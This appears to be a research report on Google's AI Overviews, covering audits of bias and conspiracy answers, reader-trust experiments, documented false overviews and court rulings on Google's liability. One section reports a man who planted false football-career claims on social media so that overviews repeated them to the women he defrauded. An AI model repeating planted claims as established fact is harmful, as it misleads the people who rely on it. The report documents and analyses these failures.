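AlgorithmWatch CH stresses that one cannot tell from the number of sources which way the answers lean. Hertweck told Swissinfo that overviews usually listed arguments for and against but sometimes explained one side at greater length, an impression the team had not yet measured. Feinheit, an advertising agency in Zurich, concluded that AI Overviews were "on the side of the initiative's supporters", while ChatGPT and Gemini gave more arguments against it.

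One agency's analysis is weak evidence, but an AI Overview could cite an opponent's article for the supporters' case. An article that argues against a proposal normally begins by explaining what the proposal would do and why people support it. A model answering a search that ends in "pro" could use those passages and leave out the criticism.

In the German audit, AlgorithmWatch found that overviews drew heavily on a narrow set of sources, including YouTube, and sometimes favoured one framing of an issue. The Swiss citations were also concentrated, with 78 of nearly 14,000 pages supplying more than half of them. Some of this concentration is inevitable when researchers repeat the same few hundred queries on a single proposal.

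### Opening with yes or no

Grossman and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how often overviews take a side. Their searches included 1,000 debate questions, such as "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?" Of the overviews that appeared, 33.4% opened with an affirmative or negative answer. The questions answered this way included whether armies should use robots, whether doctors should use AI for diagnosis, whether governments should restrict meat consumption to limit global warming, and whether immigration laws need reform.

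A direct answer is sometimes appropriate. For example, whether AI should help diagnose disease depends largely on its accuracy, which researchers can test. If the evidence strongly favours one answer, an overview that gives both sides equal space would make the matter look more uncertain than it is. A searcher who asks a yes-or-no question may also reasonably want to know where the evidence points before reading the exceptions.

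Evidence can't settle every debate question, though. Whether to reform immigration laws depends on what a person thinks those laws are for, so people who agree on all the facts may still disagree. The question about meat involves both facts and values. Scientists can estimate how much eating less meat would reduce emissions, but not how much freedom of choice people should give up for that reduction. An overview that opens with "yes" answers both parts, although the evidence addresses only the factual one.

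The 33.4% figure does not separate these cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often overviews take sides improperly. It also doesn't show a political direction, because Grossman and colleagues do not report how many answers favoured the left or the right. The measure covers only the opening of each overview, so it would count one that starts "Yes, in some circumstances" and then sets out both sides, but not one that starts neutrally and then gives five arguments for and one against.

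The opening still matters because Google often hides part of a long overview until the reader clicks "Show more", and any opposing arguments may be in that part.

Gemini 2.5 Flash opened with a yes or no on only 5.6% of the same debate questions, so Google can evidently build a language-model system that does this less often. The habit in AI Overviews may come from customising the model in Search to give quick, direct answers. Fewer direct openings would not guarantee balance, since the same Gemini model usually failed to give a neutral account of a dispute in the tests by Cattan and colleagues.

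### Chemtrails and 15-minute cities

An overview of a conspiracy theory may treat a false claim as one side of a real debate. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) reports a test of overviews on two such theories. "Chemtrails" is the belief, dating from the 1990s, that the trails behind aircraft come from secret programmes to alter the weather or climate. The other is the belief that 15-minute cities, an urban planning model, are a plot by a global elite to monitor and control residents.

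The researchers based their queries on online forums and Google Trends. Some queries were neutral, such as "15-minute cities", and others used a believer's wording, such as "15 minute city segregation". For a week in January 2026, they collected the first page of Google's results and compared the overviews, their linked sources and the ranked results.

The wording of a search noticeably changed the overviews, especially for less familiar claims. Overviews for the conspiratorial searches generally debunked the theory on both topics, but often did little more than label it misinformation. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam argue that people need facts and reasons to reject such a theory. A label alone warns readers, but those who already distrust official sources have little reason to accept it.

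On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. For "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", the overview explained how the two ideas overlap and added that critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". This example is open to dispute, because people can worry about sensors and cameras in cities without believing in a secret plot, and the searcher had also asked about smart cities. The overview erred by conflating the two concerns, which made a reasonable worry about privacy seem to support a false claim about urban planning.

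Google's earlier work on its ranking may explain why the answers about chemtrails were better. After researchers criticised the company in 2015 for giving the theory visibility, it demoted the problematic results. Overviews use the same ranking systems, so they would benefit from that correction. The theory about 15-minute cities is newer, so Google has had less time to find and demote pages that promote it. The study did not test this explanation, and two theories are too few to establish a pattern.

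*Searching for the Truth?* (Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on chemtrails, used longer, conversational queries based on believers' own posts. *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025) reports that the ranked results varied with the theme of a search but hardly with its stance, so believers and sceptics would usually have seen similar pages. Most of these pages were reputable, but an occasional one was conspiracist. The overviews usually did not explicitly challenge the theory, whereas those in the 2026 study generally did. The overviews may have improved in the meantime, or the two sets of queries may have differed too much for a fair comparison.

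In 2026, ranked results for conspiratorial searches also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. One overview cited a source that linked to a book on Amazon by a prominent conspiracy theorist. The researchers found that overviews tended to include more commercial pages.

Google replied that the vast majority of overviews are accurate and that, like traditional search, they "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". That describes search fairly, but such matching also explains how the fault arises. When someone adds "segregation" to a search about urban planning, the best-matching pages are likely to be those that allege segregation, as happened with "engineered famine" in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues.

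## Experiments on how readers use AI summaries

The audits of health and political answers measured what AI Overviews contain, but not whether readers believe it, and a false statement does harm only if someone does. Readers can catch a mistake by opening the cited pages or comparing the overview with the ranked results below it. But people click on fewer pages when an overview is present, and in one laboratory test about half of the participants accepted a wrong answer without checking it. Most of the laboratory tests used imitations of AI Overviews, and no trial appears to have measured how many false beliefs the real ones create or correct.

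### Pew's browsing data

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults, chosen to represent the country, throughout March 2025. The participants visited Google search pages 91,121 times, and about 18% of their searches produced an overview.

| What people did next | Pages with an overview | Pages without one |
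|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a source in the overview | 1% | |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The click percentages are probably too low. The researchers did not have copies of the pages people saw, so they collected the results again on 10 and 11 April. They counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched a link in the new copy, and some links had presumably changed by then. The 1% figure is the most doubtful, because overviews replace their sources faster than ranked results do and the researchers collected at most three sources from each overview. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

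Even a reliable comparison would not show that overviews cause people to click less. Google shows overviews more often on questions, and someone who asks "how old is Harrison Ford" wants a single number and might not have clicked on anything without an overview. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and grammar of each query and for each person's habits, and the difference in clicks remained. For short keyword searches, the odds of a click were roughly half as high when there was an overview, though the gap was narrower for longer queries. These adjustments don't fully account for the kind of answer someone wants. "How do interest rates work" has the same length as the Harrison Ford question and similar grammar, but it calls for an explanation. The researchers therefore make no causal claim.

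### Hiding overviews at random

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly assigned whether people saw overviews. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer installed an extension for two weeks and did their own searches. For 396 of them, Google worked as usual, with its real overviews. For another 374, the extension hid every overview and moved the other results up to fill the space.

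| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches for which Google produced an overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches for which it did not** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 (could be chance) |

Overviews reduced clicks by 38%. A June revision of the paper puts the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land. The count excludes clicks on advertisements but includes clicks on links inside the overview, so those links did not make up for the loss.

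This result supports a causal claim because random assignment gave the two groups similar people with similar questions. The bottom row adds support, since it covers pages where the extension changed nothing, and there the groups clicked at nearly the same rate. If the people who lost their overviews had simply been more inclined to click, they would have clicked more on those pages too.

The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Clicks on the first ranked result fell by about half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. A top overview both answers the question and pushes the ranked results down the screen, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. The reduction was larger among people over 37 and among those more comfortable with AI tools.

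Fewer clicks do not necessarily mean less checking, since some of the lost visits may have been quick glances at a page for a fact that the overview now supplies. If most had been, the remaining visits should have been longer on average, but in a later article Agarwal and Sen report no difference between the groups in time spent on the websites or in how often people left immediately. This finding also counts against Google's claim that overviews send websites better-quality visits.

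At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. More than 95% of people in each group had noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. Overviews did not raise reported satisfaction, but this is weak evidence that they are useless, because a general rating of Google may not reflect a few seconds saved on each search and does not measure whether people found the right answer.

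The extension sent the remaining 295 participants to AI Mode for all their searches. They clicked even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 across all searches in the ordinary group, and gave Google ratings of about 3. Many dropped out or installed other software to avoid AI Mode, so this group's results are only a rough guide.

Users of chatbots rarely check sources either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22%. Rates were lower for the other AI systems tested. Users were still highly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

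### Decisions based on a wrong answer

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI search tool gives a wrong answer. They asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery business and to choose between two cars five times. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. They randomly assigned people to use either an ordinary search engine built on Bing or an AI tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already dated when the paper came out.

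The last choice included a Toyota 4Runner, which the researchers had picked because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down.

| | AI tool | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Searches per decision | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Right choice, first four decisions | 95.3% | 92.3% (could be chance) |
| Right choice, last decision | 47% | 93% |
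| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.41 | 3.10 |

On the last decision, all 51 people with the AI tool chose the car its answers favoured. The tool gave 27 of them wrong answers, and none of the 27 went back to check the figures. The people who asked for each measurement separately got correct figures and chose correctly, while most of those who pasted in the whole question did not. Afterwards, people with the AI tool rated it as reliable as the other group rated theirs, so those who had received a wrong answer apparently didn't realise it.

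Whether the time saved justifies the loss of accuracy depends on how often the tool fails. If one decision in ten resembled the last one, people with the AI tool would choose correctly about 90.5% of the time, compared with about 92.4% for people with ordinary search, but they would need only half as long. Many people would accept slightly lower accuracy to save that time when choosing which cars to test-drive, but not when choosing a dose of medicine.

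The AI tool was a stand-in that lacked two safeguards of a real overview, links and ranked results, so the 47% could be too pessimistic for Google. But in the field experiment, 72% of searches with an overview ended without a click to any outside website, so readers left those safeguards unused in most of those searches.

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to make people more careful by highlighting numbers in red when the model had assigned them a low probability. All 120 participants used an AI tool, and two of the three groups saw highlights. On the decision designed to mislead the tool, 26% of people without highlights chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who also saw more probable numbers in green. The red highlights also prompted more people to ask the tool again.

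These warnings worked under favourable conditions. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for almost everything except the first question of the misleading task, so its low-confidence answers were mostly the wrong ones. A wrong answer given with high confidence would have appeared in green.

### How links affect trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) displayed text from real AI Overviews on an imitation search page. Their 4,927 participants were representative of American adults. Each person saw answers to searches such as "how often do adults need vaccines" and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the answers were.

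Adding links to the answers significantly increased trust, and the increase was just as large when the researchers replaced some of the valid links with broken or invented ones. This makes sense if people treat links as a sign of quality without opening them. The effect was significant for only three of the nine searches, on inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI, but not for those on vaccines, gun control, immigration, healthcare, taxes or climate change.

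Li and Aral also found that people who were told AI had written a text trusted it less, on average, than people who were told the same text came from ordinary search. This finding is less certain than the one about links, because its statistical significance changed when the researchers tested it in another way. It may matter less in practice if, as Xu and colleagues suggest, many people don't realise that a machine wrote the overview they are reading.

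Showing participants Google's explanation of how overviews work, which says that high-quality web results reduce hallucination, had no effect on trust on average. Coloured highlights reduced trust, even when some of them marked text with high model confidence. Together with the experiment on cars, this suggests that highlights make people more suspicious of the whole answer. That helps when the answer is wrong but could lead people to reject a good one. A company that wants people to use its product therefore has little reason to add highlights.

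### Attitudes to raw milk and fluoride

A one-sided overview can change people's opinions even if every statement in it comes from the search results below it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,004 Americans in April 2025. (This is a different Xu from the one who measured real overviews.) Each participant saw a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral ones, in random order.

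About a fifth of the participants saw only this list. The others also saw a 100-word summary of the same results, written by GPT-4o, which had been instructed to emphasise either the benefits or the harms. All participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table shows how far each summary shifted answers in the direction it emphasised, compared with no summary. The figure in brackets is Cohen's *d*, which divides the shift by the typical spread of people's answers.

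| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.27) |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (0.09, could be chance) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| Views on restricting it | 0.06 (0.04, could be chance) | 0.34 (0.23) |

These effects are small. A *d* of 0.25 means that the average person who read about benefits had a more favourable attitude than about 60% of those who saw no summary. Summaries of benefits changed what people thought of raw milk more than what they planned to drink, while summaries of harms shifted all three measures. People who knew less about a subject responded more strongly to the summaries of benefits. Placing a summary at the top of the page instead of the middle increased its effect on attitudes but made no clear difference to the other two measures.

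Like the 2015 experiments on ranking order, this one changed the emphasis but not the information available. It has a similar limit, because the researchers told the model to take one side, so the results show what a slanted overview could do, not what Google's overviews typically do. Participants also could not click on anything, had not chosen to search for the subject, and answered the questions immediately afterwards. Someone about to buy raw milk might read further, and the change in attitude might not last.

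*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports larger changes after people read an AI answer, though again the answers were not AI Overviews. In 21.0% of cases, people switched from disagreeing with the AI to agreeing with it. In 28.7%, they already agreed and became more certain, and in 22.1% they did not change their view at all. This before-and-after comparison can't show whether a ranked list of search results would have changed beliefs as much. A switch can also be an improvement, if someone gives up a false belief for a true one.

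### One-sided searches

People often search in ways that favour what they already think. *Generative Echo Chamber* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), an early study, tested whether AI makes this worse. In the first experiment, 115 people researched a subject such as universal healthcare or student debt and wrote a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a chat system the researchers had built, with or without links. All the systems drew on the same balanced sets of articles, but people searched in a more one-sided way with the chat system. In a second experiment with 213 people, a model whose answers favoured the user's opinion made the bias stronger.

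The finding may apply better to AI Mode than to AI Overviews. AI Mode is a chat, which encourages people to write longer requests and follow-up questions, giving them more chances to reveal what they want to hear. An overview appears after the person has already worded an ordinary search.

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found a similar problem with conventional search. Across 21 studies, people's beliefs influenced their search terms, and search engines returned results that closely matched those terms, so people found little to change their minds. The results could also affect behaviour. In an experiment described by the British Psychological Society, people who had read about the benefits of caffeine were more likely to choose a caffeinated drink than those who had read about its risks. The pattern was the same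 with ChatGPT, so the problem comes partly from what people ask.

In the paper, broader search results made people more willing to update their beliefs. AI Overviews may have an advantage here, because query fan-out can search for things the user did not ask about. If someone looks up the benefits of caffeine and one of the related searches covers its risks, the overview could mention both. In the tests with conspiracy theories, however, the wording of a search still affected the overview.

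### Evidence that summaries help

The clearest benefit is speed, as the experiment on cars showed. Participants in that experiment also rated the AI tool higher than ordinary search, whereas overviews did not increase satisfaction in the field experiment. But the car buyers had to find and divide four measurements, which is tedious with a list of links. People in the field experiment ran whatever searches they needed over two weeks, many of them presumably easy, and had the ranked results with or without an overview.

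Summaries may also help people learn. Xu, Dash and colleagues cite earlier research in which people remembered more from a summary than from the full text. This is useful when the summary is right, but it could also make people more likely to remember its mistakes.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI system reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to recognise it. An AI Overview is a weaker tool for correcting false beliefs because it gives one short answer and can't respond to the reader's particular doubts, but it reaches people who would never think to ask a chatbot to check a story.

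Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test by repeating the experiments in which searching raised belief in false news, with a browser extension that shows overviews to half of the participants and hides them from the rest. If overviews correct more errors than the ranked results do, belief in the false articles should rise less, or fall, among participants who see the overviews.

### Lost visits and future sources

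Fewer clicks may eventually harm overviews, because Google needs other people to keep writing the pages its model summarises. Across all searches in the field experiment, with or without an overview, people who saw overviews as usual made 19% fewer visits per search to outside websites than people whose extension hid them. They did not search more often to make up for it, and they clicked on Google's advertisements just as much.

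Many publishers depend on such visits. Xu and colleagues found advertisements on 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited, and those advertisements earn money only if someone opens the page. They also cite an estimate that overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. That estimate compares English articles with those in other languages, so it could include the effects of other changes to the English edition at the same time.

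News reports sometimes blame AI Overviews for traffic losses that began before their release. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Google released AI Overviews in May 2024, so they can explain at most part of that decline.

Xu and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which publishers lose money and produce fewer good pages, overviews then rely more on user-generated content, and more of the overviews' claims lack support. The first steps are plausible, though no study has shown that overviews have lowered the quality of the pages they can draw on. The last step fits poorly with the researchers' own data, in which support hardly depended on how credible the sources were. Weaker sources would be more likely to reduce the accuracy of claims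 than their support.

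## False AI Overviews: documented cases and court rulings

AI Overviews have been involved in an alleged fraud, a cancelled concert and lawsuits in at least three countries. In several of these cases, the record shows which page the error came from, or that no page contained it.

These cases can't show how common such errors are, because people share screenshots of the strangest answers and sue over the most damaging ones, while ordinary correct answers go unreported. Overviews also change from one search to the next, so a screenshot may be the only evidence of what a searcher saw.

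### Jokes and satire

Soon after AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024, some people who asked how to make cheese stick to pizza were advised to add about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. Others read that a Berkeley geologist recommended eating one small rock a day. Toniolo (2026), in *Affidarsi ai risultati dell'IA per le ricerche su Google*, links these answers to Reddit comments and the satirical website The Onion.

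The model treated a Reddit joke as advice, but retrieval also contributed to the error, because Google had to fetch the joke first. The same thread could have appeared in the ranked results, where a reader could have judged it by the username, the replies and the general tone. The overview repeated the instruction without any of these signs that it was a joke.

Google's head of Search, Liz Reid, responded at the end of that month that before the screenshots spread, almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, so there was little serious material to retrieve. She also wrote that many other screenshots were fakes. Google then limited satire, humour and some user-generated content in overviews, and tried to better recognise nonsensical questions. Reid said overviews violated Google's content policies in fewer than one in seven million unique searches that showed one. This figure excludes wrong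 answers that didn't break a policy.

In December 2025, an overview again repeated satire as fact, naming Jake Paul, a YouTube star turned boxer, as the winner of a fight against Anthony Joshua that had not yet taken place. Joshua went on to win. Satirical material had outweighed the ordinary coverage, and the timing probably helped. Before a fight, accurate pages can't name the winner, so a system that looks for a passage answering "who won" will find a direct answer only in jokes, fakes and loosely worded predictions. Wan and colleagues found that models favour the most obviously relevant passage, which would fit this explanation, though nobody has tested it on this case.

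### The Guardian's health investigation

In January 2026 the Guardian showed health overviews to charities and medical experts, who judged several harmful. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Pancreatic Cancer UK said patients who followed this advice might not get enough calories to maintain their weight and withstand chemotherapy or surgery. Another overview listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer.

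The investigation did not establish which page, if any, gave the advice about fat. Doctors often recommend a low-fat diet for pancreatitis, an inflammation of the same organ. The model may have applied that advice to the wrong condition, but nobody has confirmed this.

AI Overviews on the normal range for liver blood tests listed numbers with little context, although normal values depend on factors such as age and sex. Someone with serious liver disease could compare their results with the list, wrongly conclude that they were healthy and skip a follow-up appointment. Each number may have been right for some group of patients, in which case the problem was that the Overviews didn't say which group. A page in the ranked results can contain the same table without context, but the reader can at least see which hospital or laboratory published it.

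Google removed the overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and "what is the normal range for liver function tests". The Guardian then found that variations such as "lft reference range" could still produce an overview. Google left up overviews about cancer and mental health that the newspaper had criticised, and said they linked to well-known and reputable sources.

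Removing AI Overviews one search at a time is a weak remedy, because a slightly reworded search can produce a new overview with the same mistake unless Google corrects the cause. When Google demotes a bad page, the page ranks lower in every search where it would have appeared, but an overview has no URL of its own to demote.

### A false football career

The FBI alleges that an Oregon man and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women in four states. The man allegedly posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers football team, and sometimes as a rich Swiss property developer, while the accomplice played his financial adviser. They met women through dating apps and persuaded them to put money into fake investments. Some of the women took out loans to do so.

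*Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) describes a man who had for some time presented himself on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an injured receiver for the 49ers. Some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up. According to a court document, search engines and AI occasionally repeated his claim as fact because of those posts. He also posted a screenshot of an AI Overview that called him a wide receiver for the 49ers as further proof.

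The court document mentions search engines as well as AI, so the ranked results may have misled some of the women too. But a searcher who finds the man's Instagram profile can see that he made the claim himself, whereas in the overview it read like something Google had established.

People who manipulated rankings in the past usually had to raise a page above its competitors, for instance with networks of fake links, and then needed searchers to open it. Planted information can appear in an overview without the top position or a click, although the system must still retrieve it and the model must use it. If many reliable pages cover a subject, the model may reject the planted version, which it couldn't do if it simply copied the first result. In the 49ers case, the model had little information that contradicted the lie. Almost nobody else had reason to write about this man, so a search for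 his name was a data void, and a team's roster doesn't name the people who aren't on it.

The claim appeared on three platforms, which may also have made it look better confirmed than it was. Schuster and colleagues found that models favoured a repeated statement even when both copies came from the same user. The published evidence doesn't show whether repetition had this effect here.

### Different people and firms merged into one

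An AI Overview can contain false statements even when all its sources are accurate. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges that an overview confused him with another man of the same surname and contained false statements that he had been convicted of sexual offences and was on Canada's sex-offender registry. MacIsaac says he learned of it after a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts. He filed a claim for $1.5 million in Ontario in February 2026, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

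AI Mode gave similarly false information about a German doctor who had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until June 2026. On 28 August, a colleague pointed out the answer that appeared when the doctor's name was searched with the German word for suspension from duties. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the answer described a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment cases, all of which concerned a different former professor.

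The best-documented case involves a Munich publishing house with 12 imprints. The official text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), records the overviews Google showed on two days in January 2026 for a search that combined the name of the publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested that word to people who typed the shop's name. On the first day, the overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. The overviews described subscription traps, invoices sent after phone calls that had never taken place, and frequent name changes, and then advised readers on how to respond.

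The first source was a law firm's warning about another company. It didn't mention the publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the two businesses. The court thought this article was unlikely to have appeared in ordinary results for the same search, and certainly not at the top. Even if it had, the searcher would have seen from its title that it was about another company.

Some of the overview may have had a real basis. Google presented reviews and forum posts in which customers complained of undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and poor service. If the model drew on these, it mixed ordinary complaints about one firm with alleged scams by another.

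Merging produces claims that are false and that the linked pages don't support, so it is easier to detect than the false football career. Anyone who compared the Munich overview with its linked pages could have seen that they didn't contain the central accusation, but people seldom open the links in an overview.

### Why the Munich court held Google liable

The publisher's lawyers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still returned a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

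The publisher and one of its subsidiaries asked Munich's regional court for an interim injunction, a temporary order that a court can grant without a full trial. On 28 May the court forbade Google to make eight kinds of statement about the publisher, refused to forbid two others, and threatened Google with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

Google had argued that an overview merely displays other people's information, as a list of links does. German law is lenient towards lists of links. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled that a search engine need not check pages before listing them and has to act only when someone points out a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that nobody could make practical use of the web without search engines, and that a general duty to check would threaten their existence. It added that a search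 engine usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages and can't investigate what they wrote.

The Munich judges ruled that this reasoning did not apply to AI Overviews. Google's model had written an answer in its own words and structure, starting with a "Yes" that endorsed the accusation. More importantly, the answer contained statements that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google alone controls the model and the algorithms, and it can check an overview against the underlying pages without contacting their authors. People also don't need overviews to find their way around the web, because they can already use ranked links.

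The judges also reasoned that if Google were responsible only for obvious violations, people harmed by a merged answer might have no one to sue. They could not sue the websites, which had never made the false statement.

The Federal Court of Justice's 2013 ruling on autocomplete was a closer precedent. It treated suggested searches as Google's own content but normally required Google to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich court considered an overview more serious because it answers a question, while autocomplete only suggests one.

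| What Google shows | Whose content it is | When Google has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked links (Federal Court of Justice, 2018) | The linked website's | After a specific complaint about an obvious violation |
| Autocomplete (Federal Court of Justice, 2013) | Google's | Normally once it knows of a possible violation |
| AI Overview (Munich, 2026) | Google's | At the latest after a complaint, even if the violation is not obvious |

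The last row is not fully settled, because it is uncertain whether a German court would hold Google liable for a false overview that nobody had yet reported. The court in that case called Google directly liable and denied it the protection that EU law gives to companies hosting other people's content. It also raised the possibility of requiring Google to check a statement only after a complaint, but did not have to decide this because the publisher had complained through two channels.

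Google's other main argument was that readers can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a false newspaper headline can be unlawful even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the headline. They added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The evidence on clicks supports their view of how people read. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify".

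The court's reasoning is strongest when, as in this case, an overview makes a claim that none of its sources makes. Comparing the overview with its sources exposes that kind of error, but not a false claim that the sources also make. An overview that accurately repeated the fake footballer's posts would have passed this comparison. The court might still hold Google responsible solely because the overview was in Google's own words, but the argument would be weaker if the sources made the same claim.

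The judgment is not final. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal, and three days later the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the case as on appeal.

### Aachen, Berlin and Frankfurt

A second court, the regional court in Aachen, followed Munich within four months. On 24 September 2026, it prohibited three versions of the answer about the doctor. The court held Google responsible because Google provided the AI search, and adopted the Munich court's view that such answers are new statements that Google can check against their sources. The ruling extended this reasoning from AI Overviews to AI Mode.

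Google's conduct also counted against it. The doctor wrote to Google on the day he learned of the answer, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's formal warning on 15 September also had no effect. The court said that Google could easily have checked, and would have discovered the mistake if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a Gemini model corrected most, but not all, of its wrong answers once they pointed out the conflicts. This gives the court's claim some support, but it also means that asking the model again is not a dependable check.

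The doctor used a sworn statement to prove that the answer was false, and the judges happened to know that the criminal case had involved someone else. Other people may find it harder to prove what an AI answer said. Pfitzer, a lawyer, advises them to save screenshots with the search terms, date and time. The order, like the one in Munich, came from urgent proceedings. Pfitzer's October account mentions no appeal.

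Days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin regional court decided another case about Google's AI answers, described in Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). In LG Berlin II (2026), a company from a perfume and cosmetics group had objected to AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. Its claims rested on trademark and competition law, whereas the Munich publisher and the Aachen doctor complained of damage to their reputations. Courts can reasonably apply different tests to liability for trademark use and for false accusations, so the Berlin case is a weaker guide to disputes over false statements. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) nevertheless identifies the same central question in both cases, which is when a platform must treat its AI's output as its own statement. Until a higher court answers it, other regional courts remain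 free to depart from the Munich judgment.

Businesses may also be able to argue that a false AI answer unlawfully obstructs their ability to compete. A Frankfurt court accepted in an earlier ruling that this can happen in some circumstances, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*. Part of the concern is that searchers who get their answer from Google never reach the company's website, where they might have found a correction.

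### Defamation suits in the United States

American plaintiffs face a harder test. The German claimants sought an injunction, which did not require them to prove that Google was at fault. People who sue for defamation in the United States usually seek damages and generally have to show at least negligence. Public figures must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

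Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, brought the main suit over an AI Overview. It says that overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, so this looks like another case of true facts being combined into a false claim. TechHelp reports that Wolf River is seeking between $110 million and $210 million, and that the case has moved from state to federal court, where its allegations remain unproven.

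Google has publicly defended itself by saying that any new technology can make mistakes and that it fixed this one quickly once it knew. This defence is relevant to whether Google was at fault, because a company that corrects an error after the first complaint is harder to call negligent than one that refuses to act, as Google did with the German doctor.

Google could also argue, as it did unsuccessfully in Munich, that the information came from other people. This argument is stronger under American law than under German law. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, broadly protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides, including Google when a ranked link leads to a defamatory page. No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers an AI Overview. The protection would be easiest to claim for an overview that closely repeats a page, and hardest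 for one that treats two companies as one, because then no one else has provided the false statement.

In the closest American decision, a Georgia court in May 2025 rejected a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters against OpenAI, whose chatbot, ChatGPT, had falsely linked him to embezzlement. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong, and the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. Google could point to its own warnings, but a plaintiff could reply that overviews appear without users asking for an AI's answer, and that some readers believe them.

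State legislatures may limit these defences. In 2025, California passed AB 316, which covers civil suits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. DLA Piper explains that these defendants can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much others are to blame.
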